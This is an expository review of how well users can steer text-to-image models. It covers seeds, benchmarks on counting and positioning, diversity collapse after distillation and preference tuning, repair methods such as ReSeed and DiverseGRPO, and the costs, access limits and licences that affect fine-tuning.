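Steering is easier in the one-seed version because each attempt starts from the same noise that produced the goal image. That noise strongly influences a picture's layout, so a user who finds roughly the right words will get roughly the right layout. In the birthday example, no seed produced the card, which exists only in someone's head. Restricting the model to one seed would make the effect of each edit easier to see, but it wouldn't bring the layout any closer to what that person imagined.

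The experiment may overstate the loss of producibility, because it tried only slight variations of one prompt. A one-seed model can still make an enormous number of pictures when the user changes the words, so a more thorough search over prompts might have shown a smaller loss. If the one-seed version also had fewer combinations to draw on, its closest picture would tend to be further away for that reason alone.

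The trade-off also doesn't always hold between models. DALL-E 3 is much more capable than DALL-E 2, and people did not find it harder to steer.

Although sharing the goal's seed helps a lot, letting users choose seeds themselves made no measurable difference. Vafa and colleagues tested this with the eight models that accept a seed. Average similarity to the goal was 0.674 when users could choose and 0.672 when they couldn't, a difference well within the margin of error. By the fifth attempt, the users who could choose were slightly behind, at 0.690 against 0.695. This is what one would expect if the useful seed is one among billions and users can't predict a picture from its seed number. A user can keep a seed whose style or layout looks promising, but five attempts are apparently too few for that to help.

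ArtWhisperer also found that targets took more attempts to reach when their prompts gave more varied pictures. Vodrahalli and Zou measured variation by generating pictures from each target's own prompt with many seeds and comparing how widely they differed. To measure difficulty, they sorted the scores from all attempts at a target into five bands and estimated how likely a score in one band was to lead to a score in another. They then simulated how many attempts a player would need to reach the top band, from 81 to 100.

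Bad luck with seeds during play can't explain this, because the game fixed the seed for each target and players couldn't change it. A more likely explanation is that variation across seeds reflects how much the prompt leaves unspecified. If a target's prompt is compatible with many pictures, a player who writes an equally good prompt may get any one of them. But variation and difficulty are only correlated. Fantasy scenes and artworks were among the hardest targets, and many of their prompts named artists or styles that players may not have known. Such pictures could vary a lot across seeds and be hard to describe without one causing the other.

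If the explanation is right, the openness that lets one prompt produce four different cats helps users who are looking for ideas, but it also makes any particular cat hard to get with words alone.

### Getting the stated details wrong

The prompt was clear about colors and numbers, so none of this explains the fourth ginger kitten. *SANEval* (Ramachandran and Yin, 2026) reports that models still struggle with prompts that call for several objects, accurate counts, particular positions, or attributes attached to the right object.

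Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, tested counting on a very large scale, with 640,000 prompts that ask for between 1 and 100 objects. Three object detectors count the results. The score is in essence

score = 1 − |counted − requested| / requested

with a minimum of 0, and with less weight for objects that the detectors are unsure about. A picture with 15 clear raccoons scores 0.75 if the prompt asked for 20. These are the scores for prompts with one kind of object:

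| Objects requested | SDXL | FLUX.2 [dev] | CountGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 26–50 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 51–75 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 76–100 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Even CountGen, a method designed for counting, does badly at high counts. Surprisingly, FLUX.2, a recent model, barely improves on SDXL, which was released in 2023. The scores of the five commercial systems tested also fell to 0.16 or lower in the highest range. Those results are partly out of date, since Wadhwa and colleagues collected them between January 2025 and July 2026, and the OpenAI pictures came from DALL-E 3.

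The absolute scores probably understate the models' ability. Half of the prompts ask for two or three defects, such as blurry, merged, overlapping or cropped objects, and a model that follows these prompts will produce objects that are hard to count. Above 50 objects, human counters disagreed so often that Wadhwa and colleagues treat the scores as a stress test. The steep decline is more reliable than any single value in the table.

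They offer a simple model of how it could arise. Imagine that a picture has room for M distinguishable objects, and that each of n requested objects lands in one of the M places at random. Two objects in the same place merge into one. The expected number of missing objects is then approximately

n(n − 1) / 2M

which is the number of pairs divided by the number of places. With 100 places, a request for 10 objects loses about 0.45 of an object on average, and a request for 20 loses about 1.9. Twice as many objects means about four times as many losses. The model implies that spreading objects out evenly should help, and prompts that asked for a grid did score higher (0.45) than prompts that asked for a random arrangement (0.32). Grids might also help for other reasons, for example because they are easier for the detectors to count, and the model can't explain why a picture would contain too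 many objects.

The newest models do much better with small numbers. For *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people check 1,140 pictures from each of three models. The prompts asked for two to four objects, such as chairs, or three to six parts of one object, such as the drawers of a dresser. Qwen-Image-2512 got 92.0% right, Z-Image 71.3% and FLUX.2 [dev] 66.6%. Much of FLUX.2's shortfall came from traffic lights. It often drew several sets of lights on one pole, and the checkers judged only about 16% of its traffic-light pictures suitable for counting.

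Checking the same pictures with models instead of people gave quite different results. All 20 automatic setups understated the difference people had found between Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, and all four setups used to compare Z-Image with FLUX.2 ranked them in the wrong order. GPT-5.5, a recent general-purpose model, counted the leaflets correctly in only 60% of the clover pictures where people could count them. Small differences between image models in automatic counting scores are therefore best ignored.

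An image can also have the right total number of objects but the wrong number of each kind. Wadhwa and colleagues prompted their systems for three ginger and two grey kittens, and some pictures showed five kittens in the wrong color ratio. This is a binding error, in which an attribute ends up on the wrong object. A test that only counts kittens will miss it. If a prompt asks for three cats and two dogs and the picture shows five cats, the total is correct, but scoring each animal separately, as one minus the average relative error, gives 1 − ½(2/3 + 2/2) = 1/6.

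Some open models have become much better at placing objects where the prompt says. On GenEval, a standard test with short prompts about objects, colors, counts and positions, *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports position scores of 0.22 for FLUX.1 dev, 0.34 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 0.76 for Qwen-Image and 0.85 for Nucleus-Image. The last figure comes from the model's own developers. Nucleus-Image scores lower, at 0.71, on attaching attributes to the right objects, while Qwen-Image scores about the same on both (0.77 for attributes).

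These scores may overstate the models' ability, because GenEval's prompts are easy by current standards. *EPIC* (2026) describes the test as largely saturated and reports that the test's automatic judge makes errors in counting, position and color. A harder successor, GenEval2, has 800 prompts with three to ten elements each, according to *UniEvo-VL* (2026). Each added element makes a prompt harder to satisfy in full. If a model got each element right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

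### Which results a prompt can reach

Benchmarks measure how often a model follows instructions. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) borrow a more basic question from control theory: can the user get a given result at all? They pick one measurable property of the output, such as the number of objects, and define two sets.

The reachable set belongs to one starting point, for instance a conversation that has already begun. It contains every value y of the property that some series of t user inputs can produce:

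R(x₀, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ lead from x₀ to y }

The controllable set contains the values a user can reach from every starting point. If a user can get one to ten kittens from one starting point but only one to four from another, the controllable set is one to four. In practice, Cheng and colleagues accept values reachable from at least 90% of starting points.

They estimate the reachable set by sampling. Suppose the property has N possible values, and ignore any value that turns up with a probability below p. The chance that m random trials all miss a particular remaining value is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance that they miss at least one of the N values is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below a chosen risk δ, it is enough to have

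m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and at least N trials. For five possible positions, with p and δ both at 0.05, that comes to 90 pictures. The argument needs no knowledge of how the model works, so it applies to closed models as well.

A model can reach a value without giving the user useful control over it. For example, a model that ignored the prompt and drew a random number of kittens would eventually reach every number. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measure calibration, which is how closely the result follows the request.

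For counting, they asked for 0 to 20 objects on a white background, with 80 kinds of object, and used a detector to count the results. The best model, a version of FLUX labelled FLUX-s, was off by an average of 3.52 objects for the median kind of object. Random answers between 0 and 20 would be off by about 7, and always drawing ten objects would be off by about 5.2. Yet the correlation between the requested and counted numbers was above 0.9, so at least part of the error is probably systematic. A user who knew the pattern could compensate by asking for a different number, but would have to learn the pattern separately for each kind of object, because the results varied widely between kinds. Some of the error may also have come from the detector.

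The position prompts asked for one object in the center or in one of the four corners. The models tended to put it in the center regardless, and the top corners were the hardest to get. FLUX-s could place the object in all five positions, but far from reliably.

A model can reach every level of saturation, the intensity of the colors, and still be poorly calibrated to the level requested. When prompts asked for a percentage between 0 and 100, FLUX-s and SDXL produced pictures across the whole range, so every level was formally reachable. But the correlation between requested and measured saturation was below 0.1, so the percentage had almost no effect. Captions rarely give saturation as a percentage, so the models probably had little chance to learn what such a number means. Words like "muted" or "vivid" might have worked better.

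The guarantees hold only for the set of prompts, the way of measuring the result and the choice of starting points used in the test, and Cheng and colleagues warn that they don't carry over when any of these changes. The image experiments used one fixed sentence pattern per task, so a value that those prompts failed to reach might be easy to reach with others. The guarantees also depend on the cutoff p, which is 5% in the paper's settings. A perfect model that received each request from 0 to 20 equally often would draw each number 4.8% of the time, so the formal guarantee wouldn't cover it.

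The number of samples needed also grows with the number of values to tell apart. This is manageable for a count or a position, but a whole picture has too many properties for anyone to map which pictures are reachable. Because the method treats the model as a black box, it can show that an object keeps ending up in the center, but not why.

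## Why newer models vary less from seed to seed

With some recent models, changing the seed hardly changes the picture. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows several pictures that FLUX.2 [klein], a few-step model, made from the prompt "cat with sunglasses", and the cats look much the same. Researchers call this diversity collapse. The term refers to pictures made from the same prompt, so a model that draws cats, castles and birthday cards well can still produce nearly the same cat from every seed.

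The best-documented causes are distillation, which makes a model faster, and preference tuning, which makes its pictures score higher with a reward model. Both change the model's weights after the main training run on captioned pictures. A high guidance scale also reduces variation between seeds, but users can often lower it.

### Comparing model generations

In *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) compared four open models from one family: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, the larger SDXL, and its few-step version SDXL-Turbo. They made ten pictures for each of 5,000 captions, under many settings, and kept only the settings that no other setting beat on both of the qualities being compared. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model, gave the most varied pictures for a single prompt, and SDXL followed prompts best.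 SDXL-Turbo was almost as realistic as SDXL but considerably less varied. Astolfi and colleagues attribute the lower variety to Stability AI's distillation method, which included training against a second network trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones.

Later comparisons don't show a steady decline in variety. In human ratings that Albuquerque and colleagues collected in 2025, the newer Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest for variety, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 did not significantly beat any other model. They read this as progress, but their raters judged one named attribute at a time. A model could draw apples in five colors, all on the same wooden table, and still correctly be rated as diverse in color.

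Some models also score high on variety because their images don't match the prompt. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) found this in several models and concluded that variety scores are useful only for comparing models that match prompts about equally well. The recent model Kolors 2.0 scored very high on variety without matching prompts less well.

Current models still produce little variety when given only a prompt. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) reports Vendi scores for sets of ten pictures made this way: 2.37 for GPT Image 2, 2.64 for FLUX.2-flex and 3.23 for MAI-Image-2.5, out of a maximum of 10. These low scores don't by themselves show a decline, because older models might also have scored low on the same prompts.

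A model's release date is a poor predictor of how much its images vary from seed to seed. Comparing the same model before and after a particular kind of training gives better evidence of the cause, because fewer other things change.

### What distillation does

Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, compared SDXL with a distilled version of it. The original took 50 steps and 9.2 seconds per picture, and the distilled version took 4 steps and 0.64 seconds. They generated 100 pictures for each of five prompts. The average DreamSim distance between pictures from the same prompt was 0.337 for the original and 0.264 for the distilled version.

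Gandikota and Bau took small add-ons trained for the original SDXL, for example to change a person's age or give a picture a watercolor style, and plugged them into several distilled versions. The add-ons worked without retraining, so distillation had apparently preserved what the model had learned about how things look. But the seed had much less influence on the result in the distilled versions.

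One common method, distribution-matching distillation, trains the fast model (the student) using the slow model (the teacher). The student makes a picture from a prompt and starting noise, and the program adds fresh noise to that picture. The teacher then estimates how to change the noisy picture to make it more like the teacher's own output. A helper network, trained on the student's pictures, estimates how to make it more like the student's output. The difference between the two estimates gives the direction in which to adjust the student.

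In its ideal form, this procedure minimizes a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p_S(x) · log(p_S(x) / p_T(x))

Here p_S(x) is the probability that the student makes a picture of kind x, and p_T(x) is the corresponding probability for the teacher. A term is large when the student makes a kind of picture that the teacher rarely makes. Because each term is weighted by the student's probability, it is zero for any kind the student never makes, even if the teacher makes it often.

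Suppose the teacher draws a sitting cat 49.95% of the time, a sleeping cat 49.95%, and a botched mixture of the two 0.1%. One student draws only sitting cats. Another draws sitting cats 40% of the time, sleeping cats 40%, and botched mixtures 20%. The divergence is about 0.69 for the first student and 0.88 for the second, so training favors the first, which never draws a sleeping cat. If p_S and p_T were swapped, the divergence would be infinite for the first student and about 0.22 for the second.

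A perfect copy of the teacher would have a divergence of zero and lose no variety, so the formula doesn't require diversity collapse. But when a student can't copy the teacher perfectly in four steps, the formula penalizes it relatively little for dropping some kinds of picture.

### Why the first step matters

A many-step model refines its first rough prediction gradually, so small differences between seeds can grow into different layouts. A few-step model has to do the same refinement in one large step. If that step turns different starting noises into nearly the same image, the later steps have little variation to amplify.

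Gandikota and Bau observed this by estimating the finished picture at every step. The distilled versions of SDXL settled the overall structure after one step, while the original needed about 30% of its steps.

In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the first step more directly on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Their student's first step goes from σ = 1 to about σ = 0.90, which takes the 28-step teacher seven steps. They let the teacher do this part and left the student's other three steps unchanged. Variety, measured as DINO distance, rose from 0.214 to 0.312, with increases for 98 of 100 prompts. Handing more of the student's steps to the teacher added little, since the first accounted for 91% of the total gain. The student's later steps could evidently produce different pictures when given different beginnings.

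The mixed sampler was more varied than the teacher, which scored 0.269. Gandikota and Bau had found something similar with SDXL, where using the slow model for only the first step raised the DreamSim distance from 0.264 to 0.350, slightly above the original model's 0.337. Part of the reason in their case may be that the first step worked best with almost no guidance. Either way, a score above the teacher's suggests that the mixed sampler isn't exactly restoring the teacher's behavior.

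### Repairing a distilled model

Running the teacher for the first stretch requires keeping two large models in memory. Tang and colleagues therefore developed ReSeed, which trains a small correction to the student's first step and leaves all its original weights frozen. The target is the teacher's average velocity over the first stretch:

v̄ = (x_T(σ₁) − x(1)) / (σ₁ − 1)

where x(1) is the starting noise, σ₁ is the noise level at the end of the student's first step, and x_T(σ₁) is the latent that the teacher reaches there. The training minimizes the squared difference between the student's velocity and v̄. A student with exactly this velocity would land in one step where the teacher lands in several.

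The correction adds constants to the outputs of the network's layers during the first step. These constants are the same for every prompt and seed, but they can still make pictures from different seeds differ more. A constant added to the final latent would shift every picture equally, but one added inside the network can change how later layers respond to their input. For instance, a unit that computes max(0, x) turns both −1 and −2 into 0. If 3 is added first, the results are 2 and 1, which preserves the difference between the inputs.

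Nor does the training ever compare two seeds. It doesn't need to. If e and e′ are the errors in the latents that two independent seeds reach, then on average

|e − e′|² ≤ 2 · |e|²

so a student that lands close to the teacher for each seed must also come close to reproducing the teacher's differences between seeds. This guarantees more faithful differences only at the end of the first step, and whether they survive into the finished pictures has to be measured. The results, again as DINO distances between pictures of one prompt, were:

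| Model | Teacher | Student | Student with ReSeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.294 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.283 | 0.236 | 0.328 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.242 | 0.158 | 0.234 |

For FLUX, the unrounded value rises from 0.1575 to 0.2336, which closes 89.8% of the gap between student and teacher. The repair added 233,472 trainable parameters, about 0.002% of the model's size, and used 8,000 prompt-noise pairs. Generation takes the same number of steps as before.

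The FLUX result is the most convincing because variety returned almost to the teacher's level and CLIPScore rose slightly, from 0.3431 to 0.3450. On the two Stable Diffusion models, variety exceeded the teacher's, but CLIPScore fell (from 0.3442 to 0.3404 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium). Scores from the reward models PickScore and HPS were somewhat lower on all three models. FID improved on all three, though this may only reflect the greater variety.

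A user could also choose how much of the repair to apply. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Tang and colleagues multiplied the learned constants by different factors. At half strength, the variety score was 0.255 and CLIPScore was 0.3422. At one and a half times full strength, variety rose to 0.319 but CLIPScore fell to 0.3392, so even a repair aimed at one step involves some trade-off on that model.

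### What preference tuning does

Preference tuning changes a model so that a reward model gives its pictures higher scores. A widely used method is Flow-GRPO, which adapts a technique from language models called group relative policy optimization. For each prompt, the program makes a group of pictures with a stochastic sampler, and the reward model scores each one. Picture i then gets an advantage:

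Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The training makes denoising steps more likely if they led to pictures with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage was negative. It often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, trace the loss of variety to two features of this method. The first is that the reward model scores every picture on its own, so a picture gets no credit for being different from the others. Suppose the pictures for a prompt fall into several kinds, such as front views and side views of an elephant. Let wₖ be the share of pictures of kind k and r̄ₖ their average reward. Liu and colleagues describe how the shares change during training with the equation

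dwₖ/dt = wₖ · (r̄ₖ − average reward over all kinds)

A kind of picture with an above-average reward gains share and the others lose it, even when the gap in reward is tiny. If front views score 0.82 and side views 0.80, and each starts with half the pictures, front views make up 88% after 100 units of time and 99% after 230. Training therefore removes side views even though people may like them almost as much as front views. The penalty, which the equation leaves out, works against this.

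The second problem is that the penalty is weakest where it would protect variety most. For one denoising step it is

|x̄_new − x̄_old|² / (2g²(σ − σ′))

where x̄_new and x̄_old are the average next latents that the tuned and original models predict, and g sets the amount of fresh noise. In Flow-GRPO, g² is proportional to σ/(1 − σ), so it is much larger early on. With steps of equal length, the same difference between the two predictions costs 81 times less at σ = 0.9 than at σ = 0.1. Yet the early steps settle most of the layout. When Liu and colleagues made pictures that shared their first few steps and then diverged, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety.

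*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes the same narrowing in terms of seeds. The network responds smoothly to its starting noise, so training that favors one successful picture also pulls nearby seeds towards it. In the extreme case, every seed would lead to one of the best pictures in its group, as if someone had generated a batch and shown the user only the best one.

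*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) reports results that fit this description for most prompts. When a prompt didn't ask for objects in particular positions, a person looking through up to three pictures from the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium found a correct one about as often as a single picture from the tuned model was correct. Tuning does more than preselect, at least for prompts that did specify positions. People found a correct picture among eight from the untuned model for only 52% of those prompts, while one picture from the tuned model was correct for 92%.

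### Rewarding unusual pictures

DiverseGRPO changes both the reward and the penalty. For each prompt, the program measures the DreamSim distance between every pair of pictures and sorts the pictures into groups that look alike. It then adds a bonus to the reward:

total reward = quality score + β · √(N / n)

where N is the number of pictures for the prompt, n is the number in the same group as the picture, and β sets the strength of the bonus. If nine of twelve elephants face forward and three stand sideways, the square root is 1.15 for a front view and 2 for a side view. As side views become more common, their bonus shrinks. The new penalty no longer divides by the amount of noise, and it applies only to the early steps, so the later ones are free to improve details.

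On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with PickScore as the reward, the average DreamSim distance was 0.128 after ordinary Flow-GRPO and 0.152 after DiverseGRPO, about 19% higher. On FLUX.1-dev, the distances were 0.138 and 0.158. The quality scores, PickScore and CLIPScore, were also slightly higher with DiverseGRPO on both models.

These gains probably make the method look better than it is. Liu and colleagues ran ordinary Flow-GRPO without its penalty because the penalty slows the improvement in quality, so their baseline was especially prone to collapse. The bonus also rewards distance as measured by DreamSim, which produced the 19% figure. Other measures improved too, however. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, the pictures' overall statistics stayed closer to the original model's (an FID of 43.1 against 56.2). The published comparison gives no DreamSim score for the models before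 tuning, so it doesn't show what share of the lost variety came back, whereas the FLUX result for ReSeed does.

### Does better alignment have to reduce variety?

Some variety disappears because models make fewer mistakes. If a model asked for a cherry tree in winter used to draw blossoms sometimes, and now always draws bare branches, its pictures vary less and the user is better off. But the prompt doesn't specify the viewpoint, the weather or the shape of the tree, so a model could vary all three and still follow it perfectly.

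Zhang and Liu separated the two kinds of loss by looking only at correct pictures. They studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after Flow-GRPO tuning with a reward that checks objects, colors, counts and positions. Over all pictures, the average DINO distance between pictures from the same prompt fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Among correct pictures, it fell from 0.34 to 0.24, though it should have stayed about the same if the tuning had only removed mistakes. This second comparison covers only 127 of the 200 prompts, those for which both models had at least three correct pictures among eight, and very few of them asked for positions. It is still good evidence that the tuning removed many acceptable pictures along with the bad ones.

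Zhang and Liu also examined a version tuned without the penalty. It got 92% of pictures right, compared with 91% for the version with the penalty. But its pictures all had the same pale background, and different seeds gave nearly identical compositions. Two models can therefore have almost equal alignment but visibly different variety.

Some repairs also raised variety and CLIPScore together, as with the FLUX student, SDXL with a slow first step, and DiverseGRPO. The increases in CLIPScore were small, though, and it is a crude measure of alignment. For the Stable Diffusion students in the ReSeed experiments, CLIPScore fell as variety rose. So higher alignment need not cause lower variety, but nobody has shown that a model can always have more of both.

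A more decisive test would follow one model through each stage of its training, using prompts that specify some details and leave others open. People would discard the pictures that contradict the prompt, then count the different kinds among an equal number of correct pictures from each stage. If that count fell whenever alignment with the prompt rose, whatever the training method, then alignment and variety would conflict. If some methods raised alignment without lowering the count, the choice of training method would explain the loss of variety.

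### From too much randomness to too little

Some of the Stable Diffusion users Brade and colleagues interviewed in 2023 complained of too much randomness. Users of a collapsed model have nearly the opposite problem. The first picture is more likely to match the prompt, but if its composition is wrong, another 49 seeds may all give much the same composition. The user then has to work out how to describe a different one in the prompt.

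Users seem to want more than another random sample. In a study of *T-DIG*, a tool for recent models that varies whichever aspect of a picture the user names, 89% of participants found asking for variations more useful than accepting random samples. They may just have liked choosing what varied, so this doesn't prove that the random samples were too alike.

Collapse can matter even to someone who wants a single picture because, as Triaridis and colleagues point out, a good result can still look like everyone else's. If thousands of people ask the same model for a cat with sunglasses, many may get nearly the same picture.

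Several methods try to restore variety without retraining the model. Harrington et al. and Shi et al. adjust the starting noise, while *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) and *Don't Settle at the Mode!* intervene inside the network as the picture forms. The last two were developed for models that take many steps, including FLUX.1-dev, so people want more variety from those models as well as from few-step ones.

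## When retraining is possible and why it often is not

When no prompt or seed gives the picture someone wants, they can sometimes train the model further. ReSeed does this to restore variety to distilled models. Similar methods can teach a model to draw one particular cat, imitate a company's illustration style or follow a rough sketch. All of them require some access to the model, permission to modify it, and pictures to train on. Many users lack at least one of these.

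### From every weight to one new word

Training from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts all of them. The model card of Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, gives the training time as 150,000 hours on A100 GPUs, or about 17 years on a single A100. Recent commercial models use very large datasets. Hugging Face's *FLUX 3 Model Overview* lists tens of millions of hours of video, as well as pictures and audio, in the training data for FLUX 3.

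In *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024), Sehwag, Kong and colleagues trained a model with 1.16 billion weights from scratch for only $1,890. But someone who wants pictures of their own cat has little reason to train from scratch when a pretrained model can already draw cats.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new pictures. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, and memory is often the first problem. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a downloadable model whose generator has 5.6 billion weights, which take up 11.2 GB. A common training setup also stores a gradient, a more precise copy and two running averages for each weight, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight. The generator would therefore need roughly 90 GB, before counting the network's intermediate results, while an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, has 32 GB.

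Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. It freezes each weight table W and learns a correction made of two thin tables, B and A:

W′ = W + m · B · A

The multiplier m sets the strength of the correction. If W is 3,000 by 3,000, it contains 9 million numbers. If B is 3,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 3,000, they contain only 96,000 in total, about 1% as many. Training needs gradients and averages only for these new numbers, so a LoRA with 50 million of them would add less than 1 GB to the 11.2 GB. LoRA saves less time than memory, because every training step still runs the whole network forwards and backwards. LoRA runs are short mainly because they use few steps.

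ControlNet (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) lets a model take a new kind of input, such as a sketch, a depth map or a posed stick figure. It copies part of the network, trains the copy to use the new input, and adds the copy's output to the frozen original. The connecting layers start at zero, so the model's pictures are unchanged when training begins. The copy adds many weights. *SteeringDiffusion* (Wu and Summa, 2026), for example, used a ControlNet-style branch with 361 million weights on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose generator has 859.5 million.

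DreamBooth and Textual Inversion, both from 2022, are methods of personalization, which means teaching a model one subject from a handful of photographs. The original DreamBooth uses full fine-tuning to attach a rare word to the subject, so that the word followed by "cat" comes to mean the cat in the photographs. Textual Inversion adds a made-up word to the text encoder's vocabulary and adjusts only that word's vector, 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, until the model reproduces the photographs.

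The figures below come from Wu and Summa for LoRA and otherwise from the original papers and the model card.

| Training | What changes | Pictures | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch: Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Every weight | A very large web collection | 150,000 hours on A100 GPUs |
| From scratch: the $1,890 model | Every weight | 37 million | 2.6 days on eight H100 GPUs |
| ControlNet for depth maps | An added network | 200,000 | 5 days on one RTX 3090 Ti, a consumer card |
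| LoRA for one art style | 0.8 million added numbers | One style from an art collection | 5,000 steps of four pictures each |
| DreamBooth | Every weight of the generator | 3 to 5 | About 5 minutes on one A100 |
| Textual Inversion | The vector of one word | 3 to 5 | About 2 hours on two V100 GPUs |

Most of these runs used old hardware and models that are small by current standards, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a new run would take. The figures for the top row and DreamBooth still differ by a factor of more than a million.

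When Textual Inversion works, the frozen generator must already have been able to draw that cat, and the user only lacked a way to ask for it. In Vafa and colleagues' terms, part of the apparent producibility gap was a steerability gap. DreamBooth usually gives a closer likeness, which suggests that some details need new weights.

### When the cost is worth paying

The time and effort needed to train a small adapter on an open model are no longer much of an obstacle. Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein with a base version meant for fine-tuning, and two widely used tools supported LoRA training on it from the first day. In *IntentTuner* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2024), four people with fine-tuning experience each carried out two fine-tuning tasks, one of them with pictures they had prepared beforehand. Each session took 90 to 120 minutes, including an interview. Many users don't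 have to train anything, because people share finished adapters on sites such as Civitai.

An hour of training is a long time for one picture, but it can be worthwhile for someone who makes thousands in the same style. Wu and Summa compared their small trained add-on with a training-free method that takes features from a reference picture while the new one forms. Both applied about the same amount of style, but the training-free method took 2.2 seconds per picture at generation time, against 49 milliseconds for the add-on. If training ran on the same hardware, the time saved would equal an hour of training after about 1,700 pictures. The training-free method also altered the structure of the pictures more, with an LPIPS distance from the original of 0.40, compared with 0.14 for the add-on.

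Some newer models make personalization unnecessary for simple cases. FLUX 3 Image Klein accepts up to ten reference pictures with the prompt, so a user can supply pictures of the cat instead of training the model on them. This may not replace training for a whole product range or a subtle house style. Black Forest Labs evidently still expects demand for training. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) offers companies a license to the weights and help fine-tuning them on their own products or visual style.

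### Closed weights and the settings that remain

Training a LoRA requires access to the model's weights, so someone who can use a model only through a company's website or programming interface can't train even a small one on their own.

Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Controller*, distinguish two levels of access. With white-box access, a developer can modify the network or insert a LoRA. With gray-box access, the network stays sealed, for commercial or safety reasons, but its prediction at each denoising step is available. They train a small separate network that reads these predictions and corrects them:

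new prediction = frozen model's prediction + learned correction

In experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, this method gave a better balance of quality and efficiency than LoRA, even though LoRA had more access to the model. A company could therefore let customers adapt a model without handing over its weights. But it would have to expose every denoising step, and public services usually return little more than finished pictures.

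OpenAI's *Create image*, the reference page for its image service in late 2026, shows how little a user may be able to set. Users can write a prompt of up to 32,000 characters, request one to ten pictures, and set their size, background, file format, rendering quality and "complexity". They can also choose a stricter or looser content filter, but they cannot set a seed or a guidance scale. The service can send up to three partial pictures while it works, far less than the step-by-step access that Yang and colleagues need. OpenAI has also dropped an older setting that switched between "vivid" and "natural" styles, and now tells users to describe the style in the prompt.

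The complexity setting controls how much the model plans before it renders. OpenAI's *Image generation* suggests a high level for dense text and complicated layouts, and a low one for small edits, where more planning can introduce unwanted changes. The setting gives the user some control over the generation process but little over which picture it produces.

Without a seed, a user can't keep the starting noise fixed while changing one word of the prompt to see its effect. Editing partly makes up for this. OpenAI's service can revise a picture over several turns, and Google's *Nano Banana image generation* recommends refining pictures through conversation. FLUX 3.1 Image lets a user brush over the part to change and leaves the pixels outside it unchanged. A mask preserves the rest of the picture more reliably than a fixed seed does, but the user must first have a picture worth editing.

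Companies can keep a model's weights closed and still let users change these settings. Cloudflare resells access to closed FLUX models, and Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [flex]* lists a guidance scale from 1.5 to 10 and an adjustable number of steps. According to the page, higher guidance values make the image follow the prompt more strictly "at the cost of realism". Cloudflare's *flux 2 max* lists an optional seed for a related model.

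The owner of a closed model can also fine-tune it for customers. Black Forest Labs' API lets customers generate pictures with their own fine-tuned versions of FLUX 1.1 [pro], and list and delete those versions. A customer can get a personalized model this way without holding its weights, but depends on the company to keep it running. Companies sometimes withdraw closed models, as OpenAI did when it retired DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in May 2026 and shut down GPT Image 1 in October.

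If the prompt is the only way in, a developer can still train the program that writes the prompts, as *T-DIG* does.

### Open weights with conditions

Many people call a model open if they can download its weights, but the license may rule out what they want to do with it. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* makes that model's weights free for "non-commercial and non-production use". The newer FLUX.2 [dev] also has a non-commercial license, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry, and people have to go through an access gate on Hugging Face to download it. A hobbyist could train a LoRA on either model to make family birthday cards, but a company that sells greeting cards would need different license terms.

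Training only a small adapter doesn't avoid this, because the adapter doesn't work without the model it was made for. Models built on FLUX.1 [dev] may carry its terms too. One collection of them on Hugging Face reprints Black Forest Labs' license and asks users to agree to it. Terms also differ between models from the same company, so a business has to check the license of the exact version it plans to train. FLUX 3 Image Klein comes under the FLUX Kommunity License, and companies can negotiate for the weights of the larger models.

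### What a model learns from a few pictures

The three to five photographs needed for fine-tuning are easy to find if the subject is a pet, but much harder if it doesn't exist yet. A designer who wants a new mascot has no pictures of it, and with pictures they might not need the model. Many people also use these programs to work out what they want, but fine-tuning requires them to have decided already. They could still train on pictures in a style they like and leave the subject open.

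The choice of pictures also matters. Suppose all five photographs show the cat on a red sofa, and no caption mentions the sofa. Nothing in the training separates the cat from the sofa, so the new word may come to mean both. The model then draws the cat accurately, but when prompted for the cat on a beach, it may put the sofa on the beach or ignore the beach. This is called overfitting, which means the model has learned accidental features of its few examples along with the intended ones.

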